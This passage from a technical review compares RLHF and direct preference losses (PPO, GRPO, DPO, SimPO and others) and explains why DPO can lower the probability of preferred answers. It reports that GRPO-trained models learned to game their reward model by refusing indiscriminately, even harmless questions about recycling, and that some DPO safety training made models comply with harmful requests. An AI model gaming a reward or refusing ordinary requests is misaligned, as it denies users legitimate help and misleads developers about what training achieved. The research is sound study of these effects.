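| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| DPO, online | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |

Both reinforcement learning methods beat offline DPO on average, GRPO by almost ten points. But the scorer was a 72-billion-parameter language model, which He and colleagues asked to rate each answer from 1 to 10. It had not learned its scores from the preference pairs, so the policy could benefit from the larger model's existing knowledge. He and colleagues also tried several KL penalties for PPO and GRPO, but took DPO's β of 0.1 from earlier work. Online DPO's lead over PPO suggests that fresh samples matter a good deal, regardless of which algorithm uses the judgements to update the policy.

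A safety experiment in *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gave the opposite result. It trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs that contrast complying with a request and refusing it. GRPO used a publicly available reward model trained on other preference data. On a total score that averages resistance to harmful requests and general ability, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.2 with GRPO, 42.7 with DPO, 47.4 with KTO and 53.6 with BCO, a direct loss that, like KTO, learns from single good or bad answers. The gap between GRPO and DPO was wider for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 16.8 with GRPO and 30.3 with DPO. The models trained with GRPO had learned to exploit the reward model by refusing indiscriminately, and the smaller one refused even to explain how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint.

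This is the kind of over-optimisation that critics of reward models fear, though a reward model trained on the same safety pairs might have prevented it. Haldar and colleagues used standard settings instead of tuning each method. The advantage of PPO and GRPO therefore persists in one of these newer comparisons and reverses in the other. Neither comparison combined equal tuning of both sides with a reward model learned from the same preferences, so the gap of about one point that Ivison and colleagues found remains the better estimate.

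### How supporters of direct training can reply

An obvious objection is that a one-point gain doesn't justify the computation PPO requires. In Ivison and colleagues' runs, generating new answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time. Changing DPO's training data from Anthropic HH to the best UltraFeedback data gained 3.2 points, while switching from DPO to PPO on those UltraFeedback data gained 1.2. A developer with a limited budget might gain more by spending it on preference data.

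PPO's results also depend on expertise that many developers lack. Without the three fixes, PPO would have halved Xu and colleagues' score on easy programming problems. Ivison and colleagues found that training for more than one pass over the prompts sometimes made the model collapse. PPO was so sensitive to its settings that He and colleagues left it out of their second set of experiments. DPO can also fail badly, as it did when it scored zero on CodeContests, but a failed run takes less compute to repeat.

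Direct training can also sample new answers as the policy changes, which is PPO's main advantage. Iterated DPO matched PPO's safety on SafeRLHF this way. It did not use a reinforcement learning algorithm, but it still used a learned reward model.

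## The case that the choice of direct loss matters little

Many direct losses now exist, and the papers that introduce them usually report that they beat DPO. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announces a new version of its training library, the library offers more than 75 post-training methods, including direct losses. Some researchers suspect that many of the reported gains come from uneven comparisons. Two studies from 2026 tested this by running many losses through the same code on the same data. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for the best settings for each loss, while Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, mostly kept the settings fixed and repeated runs with different random seeds. Neither study found a loss that reliably beats DPO, although Gorbatovski and colleagues found a group of losses that tends to do worse.

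### Eight losses, each at its best settings

Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every loss the same starting point, which in the chat experiments was a model after SFT on about 208,000 conversations from the public UltraChat dataset. They then trained this model offline on the UltraFeedback pairs. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β, in most cases with three or four learning rates, and reported the best result.

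ORPO needed changes to fit this scheme, because it normally combines SFT with preference training and has no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the SFT term, ran SFT as a separate stage, and multiplied the log odds by a β. In a preliminary test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 14.8% in one stage to 24.1% after separate SFT, compared with 23.4% for DPO. ORPO reached only 13.4% when they ran SFT first but also kept the SFT term in the loss, so the gain did not come just from more supervised training. Tuning β added another 3.5 points in the main experiment. Much of ORPO's earlier deficit was therefore due to its training setup, not its use of odds.

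The table below shows the main results as percentages. The last column gives the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on six mathematics tests after training on pairs of worked solutions.

| Loss | TL;DR, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | ArenaHard, 8B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
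| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

On TL;DR, seven of the eight losses produced models whose summaries beat the reference summaries more than 90% of the time. The test used 500 summaries, so a 91% win rate has a standard error of 1.3 points, which is too large to rank those seven losses. The 3-billion-parameter chat models also had similar scores on AlpacaEval 2. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the first four losses scored within 1.5 points of one another on AlpacaEval 2, and all four beat the last four.

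### Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

What separates the two groups is how the loss uses the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are what Gorbatovski and colleagues call pointwise losses, which push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's down separately. ORPO and ASFT show the contrast most simply, because both use the log odds of an answer as its score s:

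ORPO, preference term: −log σ( β · [ s(chosen) − s(rejected) ] )

ASFT, preference term: −log σ( β · s(chosen) ) − log σ( −β · s(rejected) )

With the 8-billion-parameter model, pairwise losses averaged 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and pointwise losses 22.6%. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked this gap with a permutation test. Eight losses can form two groups of four in 70 ways, and only one of these puts the four best scores in the pairwise group. If the grouping were irrelevant, the probability of that outcome would be 1/70 (p = 0.014).

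This is the smallest value the test can produce, and it depends more on the order of the scores than on the size of the gap. The 3-billion-parameter models gave the same p-value on ArenaHard with an average gap of only 1.4 points, and a p-value of 0.057 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with a gap of 0.5 points. The replications are more persuasive. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one on both chat tests. In mathematics, the two groups overlapped at 7 billion parameters but separated at 14 billion, by 1.5 points on average.

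ORPO and ASFT are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in how they combine the two scores. ORPO led by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the same kind of test in mathematics with two other ways of scoring an answer, from AlphaPO and f-DPO. The pairwise version did better in all four comparisons, by 0.2 and 0.3 points at 7 billion parameters and by 2.4 and 0.9 at 14 billion. However, both ways of scoring always give negative scores at the settings used. The pointwise loss pushes the chosen answer's score above zero, so the pointwise versions had a target they could not reach.

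Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call prompt-specific bias, the average score of all the answers to one prompt. This average has no effect on which answer ranks higher. Suppose β is 1 and a model scores the chosen answer 3 and the rejected one 1. The pairwise loss is 0.13, and the pointwise loss is 1.36, mostly because the rejected answer's score is above zero. Lowering both scores by 2 leaves the pairwise loss at 0.13 but cuts the pointwise loss to 0.63, although the ranking is unchanged. A pointwise loss thus trains the model to correct the average for each prompt. On their account, that correction uses capacity that could have gone to fixing pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

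The researchers expect pointwise losses to do worse only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity both to remove prompt bias and to rank answers, and on a very hard one it has too little to remove the bias. They tested this on tiny networks that ranked pairs of numbers standing in for answers. Without prompt bias, all the losses did equally well. When the researchers introduced bias by adding the same constant to both scores for half the prompts, pointwise losses fell behind in networks with three hidden units. The gap was unclear with one unit and vanished with more than four.

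The explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because Gorbatovski and colleagues have no independent measure of difficulty. They count summarisation with the 3-billion-parameter model as easy and chat with a model of the same size as hard, so the explanation fits the lack of a clear gap in both cases. They also left out KTO, the best-known loss for single answers. KTO measures each answer against a reference point that changes with the policy, so the results for the other pointwise losses may not apply to it.

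The five-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 is as large as many of the gains that papers report for new losses, so the evidence supports the claim that the choice of loss matters little only for well-tuned pairwise losses. Algebra gives some reason to expect this. DPO, SimPO and ORPO score answers differently, but all three apply the same logistic function to the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, apart from SimPO's target margin. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) likewise reduces SimPO and ORPO to one canonical form, but finds no such reduction for KTO.

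### Twenty losses with fixed settings

Li trained chat versions of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The preference pairs came from models' attempts at the 7,473 training problems, so they contained no human judgements of quality. In the largest experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 losses, including plain DPO.

Eleven of the 19 alternatives scored higher than DPO's average of 49.8%. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%, and the p-value for its lead over DPO was 0.013. That would normally count as significant, but running 19 tests at the usual threshold of 5% gives a 62% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent and no loss differs from DPO. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.0026. At that threshold, no alternative was significantly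 better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, scoring 38.2%, 11.5 points below DPO.

The experiment's failure to find a winner is weak evidence that the losses are equal. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting differences of one point, but ORPO's lead of 4.1 points did not pass the significance test. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so the experiment could easily have missed gains of two or three points.

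SimPO's poor result probably reflects its settings. Li describes them as each method's published defaults, but the appendix lists a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5 for SimPO, and Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2 and 2.5. SimPO gives a pair less weight as the chosen answer's lead in average log-probability per token grows, and the weight falls to half its maximum when that lead reaches γ/β. This ratio is about 0.5 at typical settings. At Li's it is 5, so the chosen answer's tokens would have to be 148 times as probable as the rejected answer's, and in practice the weight would hardly fall. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on models from the same Qwen2.5 series, the best β was 20, which is 200 times Li's value.

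Li also compared five methods across model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Strict matching accepts an answer only in the prescribed format, while flexible matching also finds answers written in other ways:

| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B, strict | GSM8K, 7B, strict | GSM8K, 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
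| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, and Li concludes that rankings on small models do not predict rankings on larger ones. But SimPO ranks first at 7 billion only under strict answer matching. Under flexible matching it falls to fourth, and much of the change was therefore in how reliably the models formatted their answers.

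SimPO's lead over DPO also rests on very few runs. Li discovered late in the project that the code ignored the random seed when it ordered the training data, so supposedly separate runs were often identical. Li fixed the error and repeated the core comparison at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not at 7 billion. At 1.5 billion, the original SimPO score was 43.4%, and the three new runs gave 36.9%, 38.1% and 41.1%. Changing the data order can therefore move a score by several points, which is more than SimPO's two-point lead at 7 billion. The error may also have affected the test of 20 losses. For each of twelve losses, all five seeds ended with exactly the same training loss, which is hard to reconcile with the variation in accuracy.

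Li's other main finding is that differences between methods nearly disappear outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The 19.3-point spread exaggerates the role of the direct loss, because it is the gap between SimPO and an online reinforcement learning method. DPO, IPO and KTO differed by just 3.2 points on GSM8K. The 0.54-point spread is within sampling error, since a score of 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points. On three tests of general reasoning, every model trained on school mathematics scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one, so these tests could not have revealed a difference between losses.

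Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss, but they relied on AI judges for chat and did not measure how much the chat results varied between repeated training runs. Li used exact answers and repeated many runs but did not tune the losses. IPO did not clearly beat DPO in either study, which gives some support to the general claim that the choice of loss matters little. On SimPO, however, the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues deserves far more weight because they tuned the losses.

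### Why reported gains shrink under equal tuning

A researcher who proposes a loss has more reason to search for settings that suit it than for settings that suit its rivals. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) criticises the common practice of comparing the best version of a new method with a baseline at default settings. Such a comparison measures the effect of tuning as well as that of the loss.

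Even a careful search can be too narrow. Meng and colleagues warned that poor tuning might have weakened the baselines in earlier work, yet the smallest β they tried for DPO and IPO was 0.01, and Gorbatovski and colleagues later got their best results below that. Both groups trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, with these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

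| Loss | Win rate, 2024 | β searched, 2024 | Win rate, 2026 | Best β, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 0.01 to 0.1 | 26.8% | 0.003 |
| IPO | 14.4% | 0.01 to 1 | 28.2% | 0.001 |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 2 to 2.5 | 27.7% | 1 |

SimPO's lead over DPO shrank from 3.8 points to 0.8, and its 7.6-point lead over IPO became a 0.5-point deficit. The 2026 experiment searched more widely for good settings, but it also used Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3. SimPO improved too, but the baselines improved more, as one would expect if the earlier search had missed their best settings.

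Trying more settings also gives a method more chances of a lucky score. Meng and colleagues tried 48 settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO, counting the four learning rates. If all the settings were equally good and each measured win rate had an independent random error of 0.8 points, the highest score would be too high by about 1.8 points on average for SimPO and 1.3 for DPO. This would give SimPO a false lead of half a point, much less than the reported 3.8, so the range of the search probably matters more than the number of attempts.

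Choosing settings on separate data avoids this bias. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), for instance, selected settings and checkpoints for DPO and PPO on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, without using AlpacaEval scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues instead reported each loss's highest score on AlpacaEval 2 itself. They also tried more settings for some losses than for others. At 8 billion parameters, they tested SimPO with seven values of β and a single learning rate, but NCA with at least 36 combinations of settings. This imbalance makes the pairwise advantage more credible, since NCA is pointwise and had more chances to score well by luck.

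Earlier comparisons support the same conclusion. In *PORT* (2024), which tuned each loss separately for mathematical reasoning, DPO reached 58.9% on GSM8K, ahead of IPO at 56.4%, ORPO at 55.4% and KTO at 54.6%. Meng and colleagues also noted that many variants had no advantage over standard DPO. In their main comparison, SimPO clearly outperformed DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but IPO, KTO and ORPO all scored below DPO with each of the four starting models.

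### What peak scores leave out

Few developers can afford to run the searches behind these results. Gorbatovski and colleagues used 651 GPU-days, or one graphics processor running for almost two years. Designers of new losses can argue that a method that works well on the first attempt is worth having even if its best score is no higher than that of other methods.

Ahrabian and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of loss matters little. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF with many settings of DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO, then tested the resulting models on Anthropic HH, using a separate reward model as the judge. At their best settings, the three methods' average rewards were within 0.05 points of one another, and DPO beat SimPO in 47.5% of direct comparisons. DPO won 44.3% when each method's 75th-percentile run was used instead of its best. Averaged over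 all settings, the two methods that normalise for length, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, did better than DPO, and many DPO runs barely improved on the SFT model.

Such an average depends on which settings the researchers include. For DPO, Ahrabian and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, but the best values for chat in the later study were between 0.003 and 0.01. With a lower range, DPO might have looked more robust. Gorbatovski and colleagues observed that losses with a reference model were generally more stable. DPO and IPO also did better than the other losses when the SFT stage used only 1% to 5% of UltraChat. Lambert also warns that losses without a reference model are more sensitive to the learning rate and to the scale of the log-probabilities. Length normalisation may well make tuning easier, but the evidence that dropping the reference model does so is mixed. A newer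 loss, α-DPO, is meant to reduce the dependence on settings by blending losses with and without a reference model. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as equivalent to SimPO when its parameter α is 0 and to DPO when α is 1.

Other benefits do not depend on the quality of the trained model. A company without preference pairs, which DPO requires, can still use KTO. SimPO trains faster than DPO, so a developer could try about a quarter more settings on the same budget, though most of this advantage disappears if DPO uses stored reference probabilities.

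The best loss may also depend on the data. In a small study with a half-billion-parameter model, *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) found that the same losses performed very differently on different datasets, and concluded that no single loss suits every task. Lambert thinks data usually matter more than small differences between algorithms, and suggests checking this by keeping the loss fixed and changing the dataset. But the choice of loss and the choice of data can interact. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which compares ways of selecting preference pairs, found that one method, DeltaQwen, worked well with DPO but significantly worse with IPO and SimPO. A developer who switches losses may therefore have to select the training pairs again, and comparing losses on pairs selected for DPO can put the alternatives at a disadvantage.

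## Does training raise the probability of the preferred answer?

The pairwise losses that perform so similarly when tuned can all lower the probability of the preferred answer, because they depend on the difference between the two answers' scores, which can grow while both scores fall. In the worked example for DPO, training moved the chosen answer's log-probability from −40 to −39, making it 2.7 times as likely, and moved the rejected answer's from −38 to −41. A policy with log-probabilities of −42 and −44 would have the same margin of 4 and the same loss of 0.513, but the chosen answer would be about seven times less likely than before training.

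*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss improves but the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which GPT-2 Medium was trained for 1,000 passes over 100 pairs from Anthropic HH. The average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for the chosen answers and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. Nobody trains that long in practice, but the decline can start early and persist. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on the TL;DR summaries. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% lost more in each of the next three.

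### Why similar answers fall together

DPO's upward and downward pushes change the same parameters. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A result from Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, restated for log-probabilities, gives the effect of one small step, up to a shared positive factor:

change in log π(chosen) = |g_c|² − g_c · g_r

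change in log π(rejected) = g_c · g_r − |g_r|²

The product g_c · g_r measures how much the gradients overlap. Suppose g_c has length 2 and g_r has length 4. If the answers have nothing in common, the product is 0, and the changes are +4 for the preferred answer and −16 for the rejected one, as intended. If the product is 6, the changes are −2 and −10. The preferred answer becomes less likely, but the loss still improves because the margin widens by 8.

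The chosen answer's probability can fall in this way only if the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the chosen answer's. That becomes more likely as training proceeds, because training lowers the rejected answer's probability and improbable tokens tend to produce long gradients. When Jian and colleagues tracked a small Qwen2.5 model during training, the chosen answer's probability rose slowly at first, then fell as the first expression above turned negative. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives a similar condition for other pairwise losses and calls the effect gradient entanglement.

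*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) analyses the simplest case, in which the two answers differ by only a few tokens. For example, two solutions to a sum might be identical except for one digit. The gradients cancel up to that digit because the text and context are the same. The words after it are also the same, but their context differs slightly, so the model may give them different probabilities. Training pushes each word's score up in the preferred solution and down in the rejected one, and each push equals one minus the word's probability there. If the model gives the next word a probability of 90% after the right digit and 80% after the wrong one, the pushes are 0.1 up and 0.2 down. Because the model represents the two contexts almost identically, the larger downward push makes the word less likely in both, so the correct solution loses probability after the correct digit.

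The number of differing tokens is a poor guide to ordinary data, however. Razin and colleagues instead measured similarity inside the model, with what they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_c · H_r − |H_c|²

A hidden embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent the text so far. H_c and H_r are the sums of these embeddings over the preferred and rejected answers, respectively. The score has the same form as the first expression above, but with the sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the preferred answer's probability will fall.

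To test the prediction, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, without exception. In the lowest-scoring group, that probability rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, showed no such pattern. The score partly reflects length, since the highest-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer.

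Training on one pair can also affect the probabilities of answers in other pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that one update on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen answer and lowered that of the rejected one, but one update on a whole dataset lowered the probability of many chosen answers. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between answers to different prompts.

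### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the two answers lose, other answers gain. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the gainers are as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They showed both kinds with a minimal experiment, in which a model says in one token whether it agrees with a statement. After SFT, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt:

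| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and other forms of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and other forms of "sure" |

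The large change in the third row is harmless, since the model only switched to "yes" in lowercase or with a leading space. In the other rows, probability moved to the opposite meaning. This happens because the model scores tokens using vectors, and an update favours tokens whose vectors point along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. "No" and "Never" share their negative meaning, so the subtraction removes much of it. In Gemma, the difference had a component of length 0.16 along "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it.

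However, the falls in the table are the largest between any two training steps, and the harmful shift was often temporary. After five steps, OLMo's probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, but after 25 steps the largest gains were in forms of "no". Llama's probability of "Sure" ended 0.86 above its starting point. The experiment shows that DPO can push a model towards the opposite of what it is being taught, even with one prompt and one token, but not that the shift will last.

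With longer answers, much of the probability goes to the outputs that were already most likely, which is the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured it in Pythia 410M after DPO on Anthropic HH. The log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.9 and that of rejected answers by 26.4, while that of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.9. Jian and colleagues saw a milder version when they asked a model for 11 × 12 and trained it on five correct and five incorrect answers. The correct answers gained probability, but so did the model's originally most likely answer, which was not one of them.

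### How training to refuse made models comply

The most serious evidence of harm comes from an attempt to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers to each of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals became the preferred answers. When both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

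After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Results on held-out prompts were similar. Before training, Llama twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal over a very similar one made both less likely and compliance more likely. Training only on pairs of two compliant answers also lowered the refusal rate.

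Razin and colleagues' set-up probably exaggerates the danger. They used the largest learning rate at which the loss still improved, 0.000005, which is ten times the rate Ivison and colleagues chose for DPO. Their data also contained only unsafe requests, and few of the answer pairs had a clear contrast. When they trained at a lower learning rate on human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, the chosen answers became more probable and the refusal rate did not drop.

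The probability of the chosen refusals fell even further with IPO than with DPO. IPO's target margin limits only the difference between the two answers. With β at 0.01, as here, the target is 50, which leaves a lot of room for both probabilities to fall.

### When a fall is expected or harmless

*From r to Q\** argues that the average log-probability of the chosen answers should fall somewhat. Averaged over the reference model's answers, the log-ratio log( π / π_ref ) equals minus the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy, so it is negative whenever the two differ. For example, if the reference model gives two answers 50% each and training moves them to 80% and 20%, the log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, and their average is −0.22 even though the better answer has become more likely. If SFT on the chosen answers has taught the reference model to write answers like them, then the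 chosen answers are a sample of its output, and their average log-probability has to fall.

An experiment with Pythia 2.8B on the TL;DR data fits this account. The implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both declined after SFT, but those of the chosen summaries stayed above zero without it. However, the argument holds only if the reference model exactly matches the distribution of chosen answers, and it doesn't show which answers become more likely. The preferred answer's probability can also fall without SFT. In the one-token experiment, Llama's probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.94 to 0.10 even when Razin and colleagues skipped SFT.

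A large fall in an answer's probability can also be less drastic than it looks. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens in an answer by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token with the largest drop typically lost about 10. A model can therefore give a whole answer a far lower probability just because it has stopped using one phrase. This helps explain how DPO improves a model's writing while the answers in the training data become less likely. Conversely, *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that raising the likelihood of the better answers did not consistently raise the win rate.

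In safety training, the likelihood of the chosen answers can fall whether a model becomes safer or less safe. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained several models on a safety dataset and found that DPO made them much more resistant to harmful requests but too quick to refuse harmless ones. In the run they tracked, the likelihood of the chosen answers fell sharply, as it had when Razin and colleagues' models became less safe. A developer who sees this likelihood fall should therefore read what the model now writes before concluding that training has gone wrong.

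### Holding up the chosen answer

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen answer. With this term, the chosen answers' log-probability in the refusal experiment rose by an average of 29 for Llama and 20 for Gemma, instead of falling by 48 and 59, and refusals no longer dropped. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) likewise finds the decline largely absent from length-normalised DPO with an SFT term, though it does not test the loss without the term. The drawback is that the model keeps imitating the dataset even where it could do better, which may be why such a term lowered SimPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

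Pal and colleagues' loss, DPO-Positive, intervenes only if the chosen answer drops below its reference probability:

L = −log σ( β · [ Δ − λ · max( 0, log( π_ref(chosen) / π(chosen) ) ) ] )

This penalty distinguishes the two policies from the opening example. With β at 0.1 and λ at 5, the policy at −39 and −41 keeps its loss of 0.513 because its chosen answer has risen. The policy at −42 and −44 has 10 subtracted from its margin, which doubles its loss to 1.04. However, the penalty protects only the recorded wording, so it also discourages a harmless move to a better phrasing.

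Im and colleagues' penalty instead preserves the combined probability of the two answers, measured per token. If the rejected answer falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the chosen one has to rise from 0.3 to 0.5 to avoid the penalty, so none of the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has judged. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they report relative gains of over 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and over 9% on general tests. Their version of DPO also normalises for length, which may explain some of the gains. Cherednichenko and Klypa penalise changes in either answer's probability from its reference value. The probabilities of their chosen answers held steady and their models refused fewer harmless requests than with DPO, but they tuned their own method and ran the others at published defaults.

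### Easing off the rejected answer

Since the rejected answer's gradient does the damage, another option is to weaken it. Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks once the answer's tokens have become unlikely. They compared it with other methods on Pythia 410M and 5,000 pairs from Anthropic HH. The figures are changes in log-probability from the SFT model:

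| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after extended SFT | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Extended SFT, which Ren and Sutherland proposed, first trains the model on the rejected answers as well. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term equally for every pair, and Cal-DPO ties each implicit reward to a fixed target. The methods that preserved the probability of the chosen answers also opened a smaller gap between chosen and rejected answers. Extended SFT is evidence that they didn't preserve it simply by training the model less, because its gap was just as small and its chosen answers still lost as much probability as with plain DPO. IPO's decline was mild here but severe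 in the refusal experiment, which shows how much these results depend on settings and data. The detailed comparison also used a very small model, trained for five or six passes over its data.

### Removing the pairs that cause the fall

Filtering discards pairs whose answers are too similar, without changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding the SFT term did, although the SFT term better preserved the probability of the chosen answers. With filtering, the log-probability of those answers still fell, by 28 for Llama and 46 for Gemma. The remaining pairs mostly paired a refusal with a compliant answer, so the lost probability presumably went to other refusals.

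This remedy requires discarding most of the pairs. Keeping 15% of them also worked, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept. Cruder filters may achieve little. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, dropped the UltraFeedback pairs in which the reference model gave both answers similar likelihoods. Across four Mistral and Llama models, DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 changed by no more than a third of a point. They then used 100 of the discarded pairs in their own method, ComPO, which tries small random changes to the model's output layer and moves in the directions that make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. This added 1.1 to 2.9 points to the win rate, although one of the Mistral models lost nearly four points on ArenaHard.

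### Changing the divergence

Pipano and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty from which DPO derives. KL belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences, which apply a function f to the ratio t = π / π_ref for each answer and average the results under the reference model. For KL, f(t) = t · log t, which is lowest when t is 0.37. They proved that DPO's loss is the same if the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, an optimal policy gives every answer in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

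A function whose lowest point is at t = 1 or above removes this incentive. Pipano and colleagues call such functions displacement-resistant. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½ · (log t)², which is lowest at exactly 1, and replaces DPO's log t with (log t)/t. If the chosen answer's probability halves, this term is −0.69 in DPO and −1.39 in SquaredPO, and the SquaredPO penalty grows as the probability falls further. The condition is necessary for avoiding displacement, but they have not proved it sufficient. In their experiment, the chosen summaries still lost probability, though less than with DPO, and only 4% of those that fell in the first pass kept falling throughout.

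The main benefit was resistance to overtraining. GPT-4 compared summaries from the trained models with those of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO used settings chosen for DPO, so tuning might improve it. With those settings, the new loss prevented damage but barely improved on the original model. A developer who stopped DPO after one pass would have gained nothing by switching to SquaredPO.

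## Why are direct preference losses hard to tune?

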